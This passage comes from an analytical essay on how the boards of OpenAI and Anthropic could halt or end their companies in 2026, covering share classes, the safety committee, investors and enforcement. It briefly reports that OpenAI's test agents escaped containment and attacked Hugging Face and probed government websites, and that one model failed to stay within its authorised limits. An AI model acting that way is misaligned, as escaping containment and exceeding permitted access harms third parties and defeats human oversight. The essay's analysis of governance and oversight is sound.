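Not For Private Gain (2026), a point-by-point review by advocacy groups of OpenAI's compliance with the agreements, notes that two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

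One advantage of the overlap is that directors who also run the business hear more about what it is doing, which the directors of 2023 complained they could not find out. Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the business's board and to receive everything its directors receive, plus any further information they get about safety. This gives him some of the access the 2023 directors lacked, but he still depends on what managers choose to tell the directors.

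OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain complained that after ten months it had not named one. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He is a non-voting observer on the business's board. He was previously a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in December 2023.

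Managers have more reason to expect a halt from a committee that includes Christiano than from one that doesn't. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that developers could reduce it themselves, including by "slowing development as necessary".

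But he is one member of a part-time committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the business, though it had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the business as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

The directors could change this. Under the California memorandum, the business must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

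### Could the Foundation still end the company?

The California memorandum gives the Foundation no express power to dissolve the business. But the business needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells its main assets or agrees to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in investment contracts usually covers mergers and sales of control. The Foundation can use this veto to keep the company alive and independent.

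The Foundation's board cannot close the business on its own, but it could replace the current directors with people willing to vote for dissolution. Delaware law ordinarily requires shareholders to approve a dissolution too, and the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the equity. Other investors might be able to block the dissolution, depending on the voting rights attached to their shares.

A merger would now take longer. In 2023 the directors explored merging OpenAI with Anthropic over a weekend. Today the Foundation must give California's attorney general notice and all the material facts at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control. That gives staff and investors enough time to organise opposition, as Hershey's trustees found.

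The committee could damage OpenAI most by halting releases. The memorandum sets no time limit on a halt, and a developer that released nothing while its rivals kept improving would soon lose customers and researchers. It is less certain whether the committee could withdraw a model already on sale or stop one in training. OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", so the scope of the approval right is unknown.

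The directors can also still refuse their staff's demands and let the staff leave. Nothing in the agreements prevents this, though Microsoft's licence would be as much of an obstacle as it was in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic designed its board to be less dangerous to the company than OpenAI's. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted, said of its leaders, "They don't want their company to fall apart." TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson told TheWrap that Anthropic's trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

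Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust's power to choose directors was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised money, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

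That power is now fully part of a public company. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for a listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The company has five classes of common stock, and Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them is for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
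|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company formed by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Generally none | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |

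The details come from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Anthropic's Class N is unrelated to OpenAI's class of the same name.

The founders' single share has no fixed number of votes. Anthropic recalculates its votes for each ballot so that they always make up 50.1% of the total. If other shareholders have a billion votes, for example, the founders' share has about 1.004 billion. Selling new shares to the public therefore never dilutes its voting power.

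A majority of the seven founders, meaning any four, decides how to vote the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that if they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. A deadlock would therefore give the public some of the founders' influence.

Most accounts overstate the trust's power by crediting it with four of the seven directors. The trust elects three outright, while the founders' votes control the election of three others, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can join or leave that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, a founder and president of Anthropic, sits on the committee, according to The Standard's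 *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could replace their three directors with people who agreed with them, but dismissing him would take four votes. The fourth would have to come from whoever already held the seventh seat, and the trustees could not replace a director in that seat who sided with the founders. The founders, in turn, can't fill the seat with someone the trust has not nominated. The seventh director could therefore end up deciding whether Anthropic halts a release or dismisses its chief executive.

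Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

According to thezvi, the founders can also overrule the trust together with the employees. Class E seems to exist for such votes. It gives employees a say on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and it expires when the founders' share does. Libnanews reports that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment, and Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure needs broad agreement. The founders and employees can therefore probably change the trust's powers together without its consent, by some special majority.

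*Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, concluded instead that under the rules then in force, Anthropic could not weaken the trust at all while the trust kept its Class T stock, though its author found this reading "crazy". Either that reading was wrong or Anthropic has since loosened the rules.

Requiring employees to agree probably protects the trust well in ordinary times, because most employees have little reason to attack the trustees. The protection could be weakest in the kind of crisis for which Anthropic created the trust. If the trust tried to remove a popular chief executive, the founders might easily win the employees' votes. OpenAI's staff turned against their board within days in 2023.

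The founders' control will eventually end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it. The trust keeps its rights, and the board then divides into three groups elected in different years, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. It is less clear who would decide to hold back a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board. The directors could presumably claim the decision under their general authority over the company, but managers could dispute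 that claim more easily than a written power to halt.

The table returns to the four ways of destroying a company and shows what each overseer can now do.

| Act | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving the company | A veto, but no express power to order it | Only through directors it elects |
| Merging it into a rival | A veto, with 21 days' notice to California | Only through directors, and the founders could probably vote it down |
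| Halting a release | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | Only through directors, who need four votes of seven |
| Accepting mass resignation | Nothing prevents it | The board's choice, not the trust's |

### What investors were told and what they paid

Anthropic warned investors that its mission might cost them money. An early copy of the filing, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, referred to decisions that "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Both warnings are much milder than OpenAI's old advice to treat an investment as something like a donation.

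Reuters reported an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Investors who pay that much evidently don't expect anyone to end the company soon, but the price is weaker evidence of how much they fear the board than it seems.

An investor might think Anthropic will be worth $2 trillion if nobody stops it and nothing if somebody does. Ignoring the time she has to wait, she breaks even buying at a $1.5 trillion valuation if the chance of a stop is 25%. A more cautious investor who expects $1.6 trillion if nobody stops it breaks even at the same valuation if the chance is about 6%. Heavy demand could therefore come from people who dismiss the danger or from people who take it seriously and expect enormous profits.

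Lenders offer a better measure because they get no share of those profits. Anthropic's debt has a credit rating one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt seemed to be yielding around 8.5%, according to thezvi. Suppose a safe loan would pay 4%, and that lenders would lose everything if Anthropic failed. They break even when

(1 − *p*) × 1.085 = 1.04,

which gives a yearly chance of failure, *p*, of about 4.1%. If they expected to recover 40% of their money, it would be about 6.6%.

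These figures cover failure from every cause, including competition and overspending on computers. Lenders also charge extra for bearing risk, so the true chance of failure is probably lower. The risk of a board destroying its own company can account for only a small part of that chance.

Investors may have good reason to worry so little, since the founders who built Anthropic have the most control over it. Investors may also believe the company's claim in the filing that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", and so expect safety decisions to pay for themselves. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", and the listing price was set before any such test.

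Anthropic's contracts also limit how long it could stop work. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so with no revenue it could meet these payments for two to three years, not counting staff pay.

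The company can therefore easily afford to halt work on one model for a few months. A long halt to all its work would destroy it, even if the directors didn't intend that. Most of the money it owed would go to companies such as Google and Amazon, which would have the computers to continue similar work.

### Who stopped work in 2026?

OpenAI's committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions had held up a release, and that management had not pushed back.

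The committee's delays of OpenAI models are the best evidence that overseers at either company use their formal powers. They support the idea behind the ladder of sanctions, that a board can carry out a small threat more readily than a large one. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or for how long, and managers who accept a short delay may still resist a costly one.

The power to halt a release did not cover the year's most serious safety failure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later, according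 to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's disclosures.

Because OpenAI was only testing the agents, the committee had no release to halt. It might have used its approval right over safety matters if it had known about the earlier warnings, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it. If nobody did, the committee was as poorly informed as the old board had been.

In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, its next flagship model, because Astra was approaching the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Management appears to have made both decisions. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which is different from ordering a pause, and Not For Private Gain does not attribute any pause to the committee.

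OpenAI stopped more work in September. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

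These also look like management decisions, since they came out of the company's own tests and incident reports. Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, and its members may have pressed for either step in private. Managers may also have acted because they expected the committee to act if they didn't. Outsiders can't tell whether managers were worried about the committee or would have been cautious anyway.

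Shelving one version did not end the line of models. After Anthropic's filing in late October, thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that withholds one version while preparing the next loses some revenue but keeps its staff and its place in the market, so managers can make that decision without anyone forcing them.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which it rewrote in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the directors probably agreed to this one, though management would have proposed it.

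Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If it paused alone, customers and perhaps researchers would move to rivals that might be less careful, and the pause would achieve little. It applies similar reasoning to slowing AI development generally. According to thezvi, Anthropic commits in its prospectus to accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. It also presents using AI to speed up AI research as necessary to avoid losing to competitors.

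Still, the episode illustrates the weakness Schelling saw in a bet that both sides can cancel. Anthropic's pledge was a condition fixed in advance, and it would have been most useful when a pause was expensive and rivals were close. But that was also when the company wanted to be free of the pledge, and it could drop it without anyone else's permission.

### Making a halt believable

A firmer rule would have to be harder to change. For example, a company could require a year's wait before any weakening of a stop condition takes effect. Managers could then loosen the rules for later models, but not for the one they were about to release. However, a badly written condition would also bind the company for a year, and directors must keep enough discretion to meet their legal duties. The company could address both problems by letting an independent body, such as Anthropic's trust, waive the delay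 for stated reasons.

The condition also needs to cover how work restarts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a stop to further development at the critical level, but OpenAI had put off writing the safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain says the company had to improvise them when Astra reached it. Without a standard for restarting, the people who want to resume work also decide what counts as safe enough. In August, outsiders therefore had no way to judge whether OpenAI had restarted too soon.

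Outside enforcement can help, but a law that punishes companies for breaking their safety promises may lead them to promise less, so it works only if it also sets a minimum for what they must promise. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new document lacks the commitment to stop development at the critical level, and it applies mainly to models used outside the company, so it would have done little about the July attack.

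The attorneys general are another possible enforcer, but an unreliable one for drastic steps. The California Attorney General's memorandum opens by crediting OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. An official with those interests could well support the committee in a dispute over a delayed release, but might go to court to stop it from closing the company, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did over the sale of Hershey.

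Boards learn about danger from the managers they supervise, a more basic weakness that independent evaluators inside the companies would address. Christiano argued that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". An evaluator who reported directly to OpenAI's committee could have told it about the June warnings. Directors could also defend a halt to staff more easily if some of the evidence came from outside the board.

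Neither company has published a plan for what would happen to its people and technology if work stopped for long. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how it would keep its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. An answer would have to cover employees who leave, partners who hold licences, and whoever controls the trained models, because any of them could undo a halt.

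Keeping employees would be the cheapest part of a halt. Paying Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees an assumed average of $1 million a year each to wait would cost $5.3 billion, about 4% of the money the company had in June. Pay might not be enough, because much of their wealth is probably in shares that would lose value during a halt, and California does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. Employees are more likely to wait if they know what would allow work to resume.

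Microsoft's licence would let it go on using OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if the committee thought a model too dangerous to sell. A future agreement could suspend Microsoft's rights to any model the committee had halted, but Microsoft would want something valuable in return. The two companies would also have to agree before a crisis, while OpenAI still had other things to bargain with.

Using the invented figures from earlier, a plan that cut the transfer share from 90% to 30% would raise the value of ending the company from −7.3 to −3.1. That is better than the −4 for giving in, so directors could honestly say they preferred ending the company. The plan would not need to work nearly as well for a temporary halt, because the company would keep most of its value and the directors could reverse their decision.
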